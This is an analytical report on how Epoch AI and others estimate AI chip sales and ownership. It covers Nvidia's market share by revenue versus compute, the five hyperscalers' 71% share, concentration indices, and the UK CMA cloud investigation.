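Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Google does not publish how many it buys, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom had $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and custom processors made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion. Analysts attribute roughly 90% of the custom processors to Google, which means Google paid Broadcom about $12 billion.

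The next step is to find a price for chips that Google alone was buying. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then applies Broadcom's profit margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and about $14,300 at 65%. Outside estimates for the same chip run from $8,000 to $13,000. The chip count depends even more on which TPUs Google bought. Its $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips at $4,100 each, 2 million v5p chips at $6,000 or 1 million v7 chips at $12,000, and the assumed mix relies heavily on conversations with industry experts.

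The best evidence for Amazon is one sentence from February 2026, in which the company said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Before that, Epoch AI had used satellite images and company statements about two large sites that Amazon runs for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. It estimated that there were about a million chips at these sites at the end of 2025, then scaled that number up to account for the sites it could not see. The figure it published in January was 2.5 million, 1.8 times the number Amazon disclosed a month later.

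That miss is a reason for caution about the estimate of Google's TPUs, which also combines several plausible assumptions. Google has published no chip count that would reveal an error of the same size.

AMD discloses less about its AI chip sales than Nvidia but more than Google. It reported more than $5 billion of revenue from its Instinct AI GPUs for 2024, but for most quarters it combines Instinct revenue with revenue from ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion.

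Cambricon, a small Chinese chip designer, publishes the number of chips it sells in its annual report. The total for 2025 was 117,436, including cheap chips for small devices. Epoch AI calculates the number of cheap chips by dividing the revenue from them by an estimated price of 471 yuan each, which gives 7,204. Subtracting these leaves about 110,000 data-centre processors. The price estimate is uncertain, but even if there were twice as many cheap chips, the count of data-centre processors would fall by only 7%.

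Huawei publishes nothing comparable, and outside estimates of its Ascend chips disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips, the investment research firm Bernstein 700,000 and the US Commerce Department only 200,000, though the last figure may exclude chips with imported parts. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow, because Bernstein's forecast, which included more of the older, weaker 910B, comes to about 390,000 H100e at Epoch AI's own conversion rates.

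Ranked by how far an outsider can trust the number of chips, the makers come out as follows.

| Rank | Maker | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia | Reported revenue and Huang's totals | Prices, and the split between generations |
| 2 | Cambricon | Units sold, from its annual report | Separating out the cheap device chips |
| 3 | Amazon | One disclosed total for Trainium2 | Little on older chips or Trainium3 |
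| 4 | AMD | Partly disclosed revenue | 2025 revenue and prices |
| 5 | Google | Broadcom's revenue | Price, mix of chips and Google's share |
| 6 | Huawei | Analysts' estimates | Analysts disagree widely |

Epoch AI also puts Nvidia first, but its general guide to the dataset names Amazon's figures as the least certain. That judgement applies to estimates built on indirect evidence, so it fits the period before Amazon's disclosure better than the period after. Cambricon's high rank applies only to its chip count. Reports of the chip's computing speed vary, but at about 0.26 H100e per chip, Cambricon's total 2025 sales come to less than 30,000 H100e.

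### Nvidia's share depends on the total

Akimitsu's figure of 86% and Epoch AI's figure of roughly 65% both describe Nvidia's share of AI chips. The 65% is a share of the computing capacity, measured in H100e, of all the chips sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count includes processors that Google and Amazon had made for their own data centres.

The table shows that the 86% is about what a share of 2025 spending would be. Nvidia's part comes from its quarterly revenue series, and the others come from Epoch AI's evidence.

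| Company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $193.7 billion | Data-centre revenue, year to January 2026 |
| Broadcom | $20 billion | Custom AI chips and networking |
| AMD | $6.7 billion | Middle of the range, with the fourth quarter set equal to the third |
| Amazon | $4.4 billion | 1.1 million Trainium2 at about $4,000 |
| Cambricon | $0.9 billion | Data-centre chips |
| Total | $225.7 billion | Nvidia's share: 86% |

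The match doesn't prove that Akimitsu's figure was calculated this way, and the table leaves out Huawei, for which there is no good price. If Huawei sold $10 billion of Ascend chips, Nvidia's share would be 82%. But a share by value explains the number well, and it explains why the share by capacity is so much lower. An H100 cost about $25,000. For the same capacity, Google pays about $5,200 when it buys TPUv7s, and Amazon about $6,000 for Trainium2. Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales as gross profit, so a measure based on spending counts its high margin as though it were computing power. (Nvidia's newer chips are cheaper per unit of capacity than the H100, which makes the real difference smaller than these prices suggest.)

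Counting chips would give a third answer, with Nvidia's share near half. At the prices above, Google could have bought 2 million to 2.9 million TPUs in 2025. With Amazon's 1.1 million chips and Huawei's 800,000, the total is 4 million to 5 million. Nvidia probably sold about as many, since almost all of the 3 million Blackwells Huang cited shipped in 2025, and Nvidia also sold older models and kept shipping in November and December.

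The highest recent figure for Nvidia's share is about 91%. It comes from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of the chips mentioned in research papers. Researchers cite the chips they can buy or rent, and the largest developers say little about theirs, so the figure measures which chips open research uses.

All these numbers can be correct. Revenue is the measure to use for Nvidia's pricing power, and share of capacity is the one for how much of the world's AI would stop growing without Nvidia. The choice also has a large effect on the concentration index. Nvidia alone contributes 7,396 points to the HHI if its share is 86% and 4,225 if it is 65%, though both are far above the 1,800 threshold.

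Nvidia's 65% share is about 13 million H100e out of 20 million. Epoch AI says that most of its confidence intervals reach about 1.5 times above and below the central estimate. If Nvidia's total is right and the other 7 million is too low by a factor of 1.5, the share drops to 55%. If the other chips are overcounted by the same factor, it rises to 74%. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller makers and the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, which it believes make up less than a tenth of the world's total. If they made up a full tenth, Nvidia's share would fall from 65% to 58.5%. The share would fall to about half only if the other chips were undercounted by a factor of 1.5 and the omitted chips made up a full tenth. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Nvidia designed most of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, but on this evidence the claim that it designed 86% is wrong.

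### How much AI compute there is

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute has changed between editions of its dataset. The first edition, published on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), gave a total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* added that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. By July the total was about 20 million H100e, more than half of it sold in 2025.

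The first edition appeared before Nvidia had reported its sales for the last weeks of 2025, whereas the later total runs to the end of the year, so the difference of a third between them is not six months of growth. Epoch AI also revised its estimates, and the revisions partly offset each other. Cutting Trainium2 from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million removed about 0.7 million H100e, while adding Cambricon contributed less than 0.04 million. Differences between shares taken from different editions may therefore reflect Epoch AI's corrections.

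Twenty million is also the number sold, and chips take time to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a delay of one quarter and estimates that 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025. Since sales were growing quickly, a longer delay would reduce this number considerably. The dataset does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters less because most of the stock is new.

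### Nvidia's accounts in 2026

The method became harder to apply in 2026, while the sums involved grew. Nvidia changed its reporting in the quarter that ended in April and now divides data-centre revenue by type of customer. Its table of revenue by market no longer shows the split between compute and networking, which is the first input in the calculation.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than twice the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). To estimate chip sales from this, an analyst now has to guess what share came from compute. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* puts compute revenue at $43.0 billion in the same quarter of 2025, or 84% of the data-centre total. Nearly $20 billion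 of the 2026 revenue came from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. Applying 84% to the other $88 billion gives $74 billion. If all of this came from B300s at $38,000 to $49,000 each, Nvidia sold 1.5 million to 1.9 million of them in the quarter.

This figure is rough and probably too high. Networking revenue was growing almost three times as fast as compute revenue in late 2025, so compute's share has likely fallen. Nvidia is also selling more CPUs on their own, which adds to compute revenue but not to the number of GPUs. Rubin has no record of average prices comparable to the H100's, and Nvidia plans new prices for its next financial year. Some of Nvidia's contracts with cloud companies will also give it part of their rental income, which is revenue from chips already counted.

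Nvidia's new customer categories, "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", are also unstable. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, Nvidia moved one unnamed company from the second category to the first because that company's business model had changed. This raised hyperscale revenue for the quarter to April from $37.9 billion in Nvidia's original table to $43.1 billion in its revised table. The hyperscale share of data-centre revenue rose from 50% to 57%, although the underlying sales were unchanged.

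If nothing else changed, the difference between the two tables is Nvidia's revenue from the company that moved. The difference is $5.2 billion for that quarter and $18.1 billion for the previous financial year, or about 8% of Nvidia's total sales that year. The tables do not identify the company.

### Who Nvidia's customers are

Reports about concentration often also quote the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from its largest customers. *Segment Information*, from Nvidia's annual report, attributes 22% of revenue in the year to January 2026 to a single direct customer. This does not necessarily mean that one technology giant bought more than a fifth of Nvidia's chips.

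A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia first. According to the company's filing for the quarter to July (Nvidia, 2026), that may be a cloud company or an AI developer, but also a distributor or a manufacturer that builds servers for others. Nvidia calls companies that buy through these intermediaries indirect customers. If three cloud companies each accounted for 10% of Nvidia's sales and all bought through the same server maker, the accounts would show a single direct customer with 30%. If one cloud company with 18% split its orders equally among three server makers that had no other business, each would have 6%, and none would reach the 10% at which American accounting rules require disclosure.

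Nvidia's July filing is good evidence that at least some of the largest final buyers get many of their chips through other companies. Only one direct customer reached 10% of revenue in the quarter, with 16%, or about $15 billion. Yet Nvidia also says that some indirect customers each represent 10% or more.

The location of direct customers supports the same conclusion. Revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan, where many of the world's server makers are based, rose from $12.0 billion in the quarter to April to $27.0 billion in the quarter to July. Revenue from American companies fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, although sales to hyperscale customers grew by 13%. This is probably because Taiwanese assemblers bought chips that American companies would previously have bought directly, or that were always destined for American companies, not because demand for AI compute moved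 to Taiwan.

The large direct customers' purchases change just as sharply. Three of them accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue over the half-year, but only one reached 10% in the second quarter. At least two must therefore have bought more than $12 billion in the first quarter and less than $10 billion in the second, even though Nvidia's total sales rose by 18% over the same period. A change of assembler would explain such a drop more easily than a fall in a large cloud company's demand for GPUs.

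Some direct customers may still be final owners, because the definition includes cloud companies. The percentages are sound evidence of how much Nvidia depends on a few buyers, but they can't show who ends up with the chips. They are even less informative about who uses the chips. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed AI developer generated a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue just by renting cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

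Nvidia already estimates what its indirect customers buy, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. If it published those estimates by company, with the number of each model shipped, they would replace the price assumptions and most of the guesswork about buyers. Google's purchases of TPUs would still be missing. A yearly count from Google or Broadcom, like the one Cambricon provides, would reduce the uncertainty in the 65% figure for Nvidia more than any other record.

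## Whether five companies own most AI compute

Epoch AI estimates in its AI Chip Owners dataset that five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Estimating who owns the world's AI chips is harder than counting them, because Nvidia rarely names its customers and few of those customers report how many chips they have. There is strong evidence that the five own more than half of the compute, but the exact figure of 71% depends on several judgements. Ownership is still not highly concentrated by the standard that American merger authorities use.

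### Why Epoch AI first said two-thirds

In spring 2026, Epoch AI put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The later figure of 71% covers the same chips but corrects an error in the world total. Until 15 April, the dataset counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other" owners, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5% (Epoch AI, 2026). The five companies' 14.2 million H100e made up 68% of the inflated total of 21 million, and they make up 71% of the corrected total of 20 million.

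A page's date does not reliably show which figure the page contains. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) is dated 6 April but gives the corrected share, "over 70%", so Epoch AI presumably edited the text later.

At the end of April, Epoch AI also added an estimate of the Nvidia chips that smugglers took to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e. This should barely affect the hyperscalers' share, because most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, so they were already in the world total under "Other".

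### How Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, since it knows of no completed sales to outside customers before 2026. Most of the difficulty is in dividing Nvidia's roughly 13 million H100e among owners.

Nvidia's executives often say how much of the company's data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, but they do not always mean the same group of customers.

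| Quarter ending | Nvidia's description | Share | Companies, according to Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | The same four |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
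| January 2026 | Top five cloud providers and hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

The five companies' share of data-centre revenue fell from a little over 60% in mid-2025 to a little over 50% in the quarter to January 2026. The reported percentages show little change because the earlier ones exclude Meta, which probably accounted for another 11–13%. Nvidia said that the five companies' purchases were still growing in the quarter to January, but more slowly than other customers' purchases.

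Nvidia disclosed the percentages, but Epoch AI inferred which companies they cover. Epoch AI also assumes that the percentages include chips the five companies bought through server makers. This assumption is reasonable because so many of Nvidia's chips are sold through intermediaries that direct purchases alone could hardly reach half.

Epoch AI bases each company's share on two sets of analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated shares of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025. Omdia, a research firm, estimated how many Hopper chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Epoch AI scales these counts to total 45% of Nvidia's revenue.

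| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, scaled | Epoch AI, share of data-centre revenue in 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | – | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

The third column of figures is higher than the first two because data-centre products made up only about 88% of Nvidia's revenue. Meta's 9.5% of total revenue, for example, becomes 11% of data-centre revenue (9.5 ÷ 0.88). Bloomberg's and Omdia's figures are close on the companies' relative sizes. Comparing them cannot confirm the companies' combined share, because Epoch AI scaled Omdia's figures to add up to 45%, a total it chose itself.

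Omdia's counts can also mislead readers who treat all chips as equal. Fortune (2024) reported from the same estimates that ByteDance and Tencent each bought about 230,000 Hopper chips that year, slightly more than Meta. But the H20, Nvidia's Hopper chip for China that year, has about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed. If the two Chinese companies bought only H20s, each acquired about 35,000 H100e, less than a sixth of Meta's total.

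Records of individual machines would be better evidence than analysts' estimates, but there are too few of them. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 200,000 Hopper chips at the Colossus 1 data centre of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), 49,152 at Meta and 14,400 in Microsoft's Eagle system. A ranking based on these records would put Microsoft behind the German research centre at Jülich, which has 23,536, even though Microsoft is probably Nvidia's largest customer. Companies' own statements are also rare. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, which would have been about 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of sales, but it never confirmed that it did.

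Epoch AI had no comparable analysts' estimates for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute as in 2024, so it carried the 2024 shares forward and adjusted them to fit Nvidia's statements. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a combined share of 37% and Oracle had less than 8%, so the four cloud companies together had less than 45%. Nvidia reported about 50% for most of 2025. To close the gap of five points or more, Epoch AI raised Amazon's and Google's shares by about two points each and also raised Oracle's.

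This division is a judgement, since Nvidia did not say who bought the extra chips. According to press reports, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell servers by January 2025, and $10 billion is about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year. Customers later cancelled or delayed some of these orders, but the reports still make it unlikely that Google or Amazon had largely stopped buying from Nvidia.

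### Capital expenditure as evidence

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. All five companies publish their capex, but none reports how much goes to AI chips. Epoch AI uses capex to check whether the estimated Nvidia purchases are plausible. If Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's $193.7 billion of data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026, it spent about $21 billion with Nvidia, or 30% of its capex.

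| Company | Assumed share of Nvidia's revenue | Implied spending | Capex | Nvidia's part of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 11% | $21 billion | $72 billion | 30% |
| Meta | 13% | $25 billion | $72 billion | 35% |
| Microsoft | 21% | $41 billion | about $110 billion | 37% |
| Oracle | 7.5% | $15 billion | about $35 billion | 42% |

The share of Meta's capital expenditure that went to Nvidia had risen to about 30% by 2024. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, that share would have levelled off or fallen while Meta was spending much more on AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%.

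The argument for raising Meta's figure above the analysts' 11% is weak. Nvidia's share of Meta's capex could also have stopped rising because Meta was paying for land, buildings and power before the chips arrived. Epoch AI's second model, which starts from total capex and estimates chip spending directly, also gives about 11% for Meta, and gives about 18% for Microsoft instead of 21%. If both lower figures were right and no other hyperscaler had bought the difference, the five companies' share of world compute would fall from 71% to about 69%.

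Capex is more informative about Oracle because Oracle leases its buildings and says the "vast majority" of its capex goes on equipment. Its capex was about half of Meta's, which would suggest that Oracle accounted for roughly 6% of Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI raises this to 7–8%, or just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had about half that amount, which is plausible for Oracle's largest project.

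Capex sets no useful limit for Google or Amazon. Google's capex was about $90 billion in 2025, about $18 billion more than Meta's. But Google paid $12–13 billion for TPUs alone, and Epoch AI thinks the data centres built around them cost several times as much. This is consistent with the analysts' view that Google buys less from Nvidia than Meta does, but it doesn't show how much less. Amazon has the highest capex of the five, but a large part of it pays for warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

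Hyperscalers' capex quadrupled after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This growth doesn't prove that ownership is becoming more concentrated, because the hyperscalers' share of compute rises only if everyone else's purchases grow more slowly.

### The correction for bulk discounts

Large buyers pay less per chip, so a hyperscaler with 10% of Nvidia's revenue gets slightly more than 10% of the chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for servers than neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI corrects for this with the formula

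chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

where h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, about 50%, and d is their discount. If other customers pay $100 and hyperscalers pay $90, the average price is $95. Each dollar then buys a hyperscaler 95 ÷ 90 = 1.056 times as many chips as the average price would suggest. A 5% discount gives 1.026, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.03 to 1.06. Without the correction, the five companies' share of world compute would be one or two points lower.

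The following table separates what companies have disclosed from what analysts estimated and what Epoch AI decided.

| Input | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Largest customers' joint share of Nvidia's revenue | Disclosure by Nvidia, with membership inferred |
| Each company's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 | Analysts' estimates |
| Each company's share in 2025 | Judgement, guided by capex and Nvidia's statements |
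| Hyperscalers' discount | Analyst's estimate, with a judgement that neoclouds represent other buyers |
| TPUs to Google, Trainium to Amazon | Judgement, based on the absence of known outside sales |
| AMD's chips, mostly to Meta and Microsoft | One analyst's estimate for 2024, extended to 2025 by judgement |

AMD's row is the least certain, but it matters little because AMD's AI chips make up only about a twentieth of world compute. Omdia attributed about half of the 2024 sales of AMD's main AI chip to Meta, and Epoch AI's range for 2025 is 30% to 60%.

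### How secure the majority is

The claim that the five companies own more than half of AI compute does not depend on most of these judgements. According to Nvidia's statements, the five together account for half or more of its revenue. Half of Nvidia's compute is 6.5 million H100e. Google's TPUs add almost 4 million and Amazon's Trainium2 chips about 0.9 million, for a total of roughly 11.3 million, or 56% of the world's 20 million. This calculation leaves out discounts, AMD's chips and all estimates of individual companies' shares of Nvidia's sales.

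The weakest input to the estimate of the five companies' share is the number of TPUs. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the compute from TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100 equivalents, and at the low end the five companies would still own 55% of AI compute. With the central TPU estimate, their share would fall to half if they owned only 40% of the compute from Nvidia chips, which would contradict Nvidia's statements. It would also fall to half if other owners had another 2.6 million H100 equivalents missing from the dataset. That is more than the total Epoch AI believes it leaves out, some of which belongs to Meta and Microsoft.

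Epoch AI doesn't use strict legal criteria to assign ownership, so some of this compute might legally belong to joint ventures or outside investors. Even so, the five companies would probably still own most AI compute. If every chip listed under Oracle legally belonged to someone else, the other four would still own about 65% of the total in Epoch AI's full estimate.

The increase in the five companies' share from 63% to 71% is less certain than their majority. The January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's chip sales table implies a world stock of about 2.5 million H100e at the end of March 2024. If the five companies held 63% of that, they owned about 55% of the Nvidia compute, compared with around 60% at the end of 2025. Had their share of Nvidia compute stayed at 55%, their share of all compute would have reached only about 68%. So roughly three of the eight percentage points depend on how Epoch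 AI divided Nvidia's sales, including its adjustments for 2025. Most of the remaining increase comes from the growing number of TPUs.

Missing data may also exaggerate the trend. Epoch AI has no data on TPU sales from before late 2022, so its figure for early 2024 leaves out some of Google's older chips. Including 100,000 H100e of older TPUs would raise the early 2024 share by more than a percentage point. Eliminating the whole increase would require about 700,000 H100e, far more than the older TPUs are likely to have provided.

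### The concentration index gives a different verdict

Calculating the HHI requires a share for each owner. Epoch AI gives Google 25%, which leaves 46 points of the five hyperscalers' combined 71% for the other four. Dividing those points in proportion to each company's estimated purchases of Nvidia and AMD chips plus its own chips gives about 17% for Microsoft, 12% for Amazon, 11% for Meta and 6% for Oracle. These shares are approximate, but Epoch AI separately says Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world total, which is close to the 36% here.

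| Owner | Share of AI compute | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 12% | 144 |
| Meta | 11% | 121 |
| Oracle | 6% | 36 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total | 78.1% | 1,241 |

The remaining 22% belongs to Chinese companies, smaller neoclouds, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories and projects supported by governments outside the United States. If all these owners are tiny, the index stays at about 1,240. Epoch AI believes CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. If so, none of them has more than 4.3%, and the index cannot exceed about 1,330.

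Both figures are well below the merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800. The conclusion does not depend on CoreWeave's rank. Even if one unknown company owned the entire remaining 22%, the index would still be about 1,720.

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, but the index of 1,240–1,330 is about what eight equal-sized owners would produce. It is a little lower than Akimitsu's 1,410 for cloud revenue and far lower than the 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory. Readers given only the 71% share might imagine one or two dominant owners, when even Google has only a quarter. They might also miss, if told only that the index is moderate, that five companies with headquarters in the same country own most of the world's AI chips.

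### Google's lead depends on the unit

Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from TPUs. Google buys these chips without paying Nvidia's profit margin, so its share of AI compute is much smaller when measured in money. The next table uses the January chip sales data but reduces the number of Trainium2 chips to the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. It assumes Google bought 9% of Nvidia's chips, and Microsoft bought 21% of Nvidia's and 30% of AMD's.

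| Unit | TPUs' share of the world total | Google's share | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations (H100e) | 18% | 24% | 16% |
| Rated power of the chips | 17% | 23% | 15% |
| Estimated purchase cost | 7% | 14% | 18% |

Measured by cost, the largest owner is Microsoft rather than Google. The five companies' joint share is about 56–60%, which is still a majority but by a much smaller margin, and the HHI falls to roughly 760 before adding the smaller owners. Cost is the right unit for asking who has invested most in AI chips, but H100e is better for asking who could train the largest models.

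Measuring compute in 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations should make little difference, though Epoch AI's table does not include 16-bit figures. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit operations for an earlier estimate of the same companies' holdings. An H100 performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Most newer AI chips have the same ratio, so their value in H100e is the same in either unit. The main exceptions are older chips such as the TPUv4, which is no faster at 8 bits. Using 16-bit operations would double its value in H100e, but all the TPUv4s in the table come to less than 40,000 H100e.

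Epoch AI notes that the H100e conversion is most accurate for training, which is usually limited by the speed of arithmetic. For inference, Google's lead could be larger or smaller than it is in H100e.

### Reading overlapping confidence intervals

Epoch AI gives 90% confidence intervals for most holdings, and some of them overlap. Epoch AI points out that even when two companies' intervals overlap, it can be clear which company is ahead if the same uncertainty affects both.

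Suppose, using invented figures, that Nvidia had sold between 11 million and 15 million H100e, and that Microsoft owned 19–23% of them and Meta 11–15%. Microsoft would then own between 2.1 million and 3.5 million, and Meta between 1.2 million and 2.3 million. These ranges overlap, but Microsoft would own more whatever the total, because its lowest possible share is larger than Meta's highest. Meta could have 2.3 million only if Nvidia had sold 15 million, and in that case Microsoft would have at least 2.9 million.

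When Google is compared with Microsoft, an error in the number of TPUs affects only Google's total. Even at the low end of the TPU estimate, Google would have about 4.3 million H100e, including its Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft has about 3.4 million, and the true figure would have to be about a quarter higher to match Google's low-end total. Google's first place in H100e is therefore fairly secure.

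It is unclear whether Amazon or Meta owns more AI compute. Their shares are only about a percentage point apart, and Amazon's total depends on Trainium chips, for which Epoch AI has published no uncertainty interval. Epoch AI leaves out the interval when it has no probabilistic model for a figure, so a missing interval doesn't mean the figure is certain.

### What has changed since 2025, and what would settle the shares

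In late November 2026, Epoch AI's page on the five companies' share still ended with the fourth quarter of 2025. The 71% may be well out of date, because Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. If it tripled again in 2026, two thirds of the compute at the end of the year would be new, and the five companies would have lost their majority only if they had bought less than 40% of that new compute. That seems unlikely, because "Hyperscale" customers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in early 2026, though Nvidia does not name the companies in that category.

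Epoch AI will also have to change its rule for TPUs, because the existing rule would count all the chips Anthropic has ordered from Broadcom as Google's. The order is for $21 billion of TPUv7s, and deliveries probably began in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the planned gigawatt of capacity amounts to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e.

The most useful new data would be a year-end count of the AI chips each of the five companies owns, broken down by chip model. Google's count matters most because Google is probably the largest owner. If Microsoft and Meta reported spending on chips separately from spending on buildings, analysts could estimate their Nvidia purchases much more accurately. A list of the companies in Nvidia's "Hyperscale" category would at least show whether the percentages Nvidia reports for it cover the same customers each quarter.

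## Cloud capacity in the UK market investigation and CoreWeave's filings

Outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips the hyperscalers own because the companies do not publish counts, but a regulator can demand the figures. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated cloud services between 2023 and 2025 and obtained the largest providers' data-centre capacity in megawatts, but those figures combine AI chips with ordinary servers. CoreWeave, a much smaller cloud company, has published both its chip count and its power capacity, so outsiders can estimate its AI capacity more directly.

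### What the CMA collected

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, referred cloud services to the CMA in October 2023, and the CMA issued its final decision on 31 July 2025, according to its *Cloud services market investigation* page. The Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA require companies to supply documents and data during such an investigation and fine those that refuse.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google, Oracle, IBM and a few smaller providers gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) data on their revenue, numbers of new customers and data-centre capacity. The capacity figures covered the UK, Europe and the world from 2020 to 2023, with the companies' forecasts up to 2026, according to the CMA's *Provisional decision report* (2025). For market totals, the CMA bought data from two research firms, IDC and Synergy, and removed companies whose services did not fit its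 definitions.

In the public version, the CMA replaced most shares with ranges five or ten percentage points wide and deleted the capacity forecasts. It did disclose that Microsoft was the only large provider whose share of European capacity would grow.

### A separate market for AI computing

The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) divides cloud services into infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw processing, storage and networking, and platform as a service (PaaS), which provides tools for building and running software. The market covers the UK and the European Economic Area. The CMA's earlier *Updated issues statement* proposed leaving out servers that businesses run for themselves, because customers have specific reasons for using the public cloud and moving takes time and money.

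The CMA's *Summary of provisional decision* also treats infrastructure based on "accelerated compute" as a separate market from ordinary infrastructure. The CMA's *Glossary* defines accelerated compute as specialist chips such as GPUs, and related services, for customers who develop or deploy large AI models. The CMA therefore found a problem in a market that mostly excludes AI computing.

| Company | UK IaaS revenue, 2023 | IaaS revenue, 2024 (final decision) | European capacity in MW, 2023 | World capacity in MW, 2023 |
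|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 40–50% | 30–40% | 30–40% | 40–50% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 30–40% | 40–50% | 30–40% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Oracle | 0–5% | Smaller than Google's | 0–5% | 5–10% |

Amazon's drop between the first two columns may be small, since a fall from 40.5% to 39.5% would be enough to change the range. The final decision also defines a market wider than the UK.

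The CMA calculated an HHI above 3,000 for IaaS in every year from 2020 to 2023, and above 1,900 for PaaS. Under its guidance, a market with an HHI over 2,000 is highly concentrated. Readers can't reproduce the index from the published market shares because they are given as wide ranges. For 2024, the three largest providers would contribute 1,825 points at the low ends of their ranges (30%, 30% and 5%) and 3,300 at the high ends (40%, 40% and 10%).

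Concentration was only part of the case against Microsoft and AWS. The CMA also found that both had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Switching was difficult because customers had to pay "egress fees" to move their data out and their staff were used to one provider's systems. Microsoft also charged rival clouds more for software such as Windows Server. These problems affect a bank or hospital with years of data in one cloud, but they are weak evidence about whether an AI developer can find 50,000 GPUs.

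### What the CMA said about AI chips

The CMA found that Microsoft, AWS and Google were all strong suppliers of AI computing and that other cloud providers were significantly weaker. But it decided that AI was "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics in cloud services". Accelerated compute had few customers, mainly AI model developers, and was no substitute for ordinary servers. The summary of the decision gives no market shares for accelerated compute.

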